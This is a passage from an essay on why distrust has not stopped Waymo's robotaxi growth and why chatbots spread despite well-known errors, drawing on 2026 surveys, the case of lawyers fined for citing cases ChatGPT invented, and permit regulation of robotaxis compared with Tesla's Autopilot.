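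The best figures for 2026 come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February. In *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one and only 7% would be very or extremely comfortable. Among people who had taken a ride, 40% were very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Riding may well reassure people, but those who were already comfortable were also more likely to ride. Batur and Pendyala describe a larger survey from February and March, which found that about one adult in 14 had taken a ride.

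Such widespread unease has not stopped Waymo's growth, because the company needs few riders. If each of its half a million weekly rides carried a different adult, those riders would make up about 0.2% of American adults. Opinion could get much worse among everyone else without reducing Waymo's ridership. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of the 1,280 residents polled in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) had used a driverless ride service.

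This may also explain why YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that in 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo declined while their willingness to consider using it rose. Impression is a net score, the share of people with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. In an invented example, 20 people in 100 like the brand, 10 dislike it and the rest have no view, and 8 would consider a ride. As the service spreads and gets into the news, those numbers rise to 30 who like it, 25 who dislike it and 14 who would consider a ride. The impression score falls from 10 to 5, although nobody who liked Waymo has changed their mind. YouGov's result fits other explanations too, but it is a good example of trust and reliance moving in opposite directions.

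Reimer thinks people accept a technology more readily when they understand its limits. Pavlov reports in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* that 58% of Americans could correctly define full automation in 2026, up from 43% two years earlier, but an index of their confidence in it had not changed. This is some evidence against Reimer's view, though people who can define full automation may not know when a car will fail.

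Distrust could still slow deployment through politics, even if companies lose no customers. People who never intend to ride in a robotaxi still vote, and many share the road with robotaxis. In a June 2026 poll (Ardary 2026, *Poll*), Texans supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

### Why chatbots spread despite their errors

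Chatbots make far more mistakes than robotaxis, and their use has grown much faster. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 800 million two years later. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all. This growth continued even though the errors were well known. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, a silent failure that became very public.

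Use of AI has grown even though many people do not trust it. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the countries with earlier figures, trust had fallen since the release of ChatGPT, while use had risen. Pew found in the same year that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021.

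The harm done by a single error explains part of the contrast. Suppose a chatbot saves ten minutes on a task but gets one in ten wrong, and each mistake takes half an hour to fix. The user still saves 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 7 minutes per task on average. A robotaxi service that made a fatal mistake on one trip in 10,000 would kill about 50 people a week at Waymo's present volume. People can reasonably accept an error rate in a chatbot that would be intolerable in a robotaxi.

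But the freeway incidents hurt nobody, so the amount of harm alone does not explain why Waymo lost access to California's freeways. Who would be harmed by the next mistake seems to matter more. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has chosen to use it and takes the risk of a bad answer. Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's test, and road crews on Route 101 cannot choose to avoid Waymo's cars. The contrast isn't perfect, since the lawyers' client did not choose ChatGPT either, but bystanders have a stronger claim to protection than customers do.

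Ease of checking is a weaker explanation than it seems, because many users don't check. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. Still, a user can verify a chatbot's answer before acting on it, while a passenger has no time to verify a lane change. Having that option may reassure people, or make them blame themselves when something goes wrong, as the judge blamed the lawyers.

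Regulators also have much more control over robotaxis than over chatbots. A company needs a permit to run robotaxis in California, and the DMV can withdraw or restrict it immediately, while chatbots generally need no permit. Italy's data protection authority got ChatGPT taken offline there in the spring of 2023, but mainly over privacy, and OpenAI restored the service within about a month.

These explanations are hard to separate because driverless cars both require state permits and can kill bystanders when they make a mistake. Driver-assistance systems help a little to separate them. Tesla's Autopilot uses neural networks to read the road, its failures can kill people outside the car, and a driver may have only a second or two to notice them. If danger to others were enough to slow deployment, the deaths linked to Autopilot should have slowed it, as happened with Uber. But Tesla kept selling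 it, and didn't need the kind of permit that Cruise lost. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars under pressure from federal regulators, but it changed their software remotely and sales continued. This suggests that the permit requirement is the main thing that slows deployment, although the comparison is flawed because the law holds a Tesla's driver responsible for watching the road, and a robotaxi has no driver to hold responsible.
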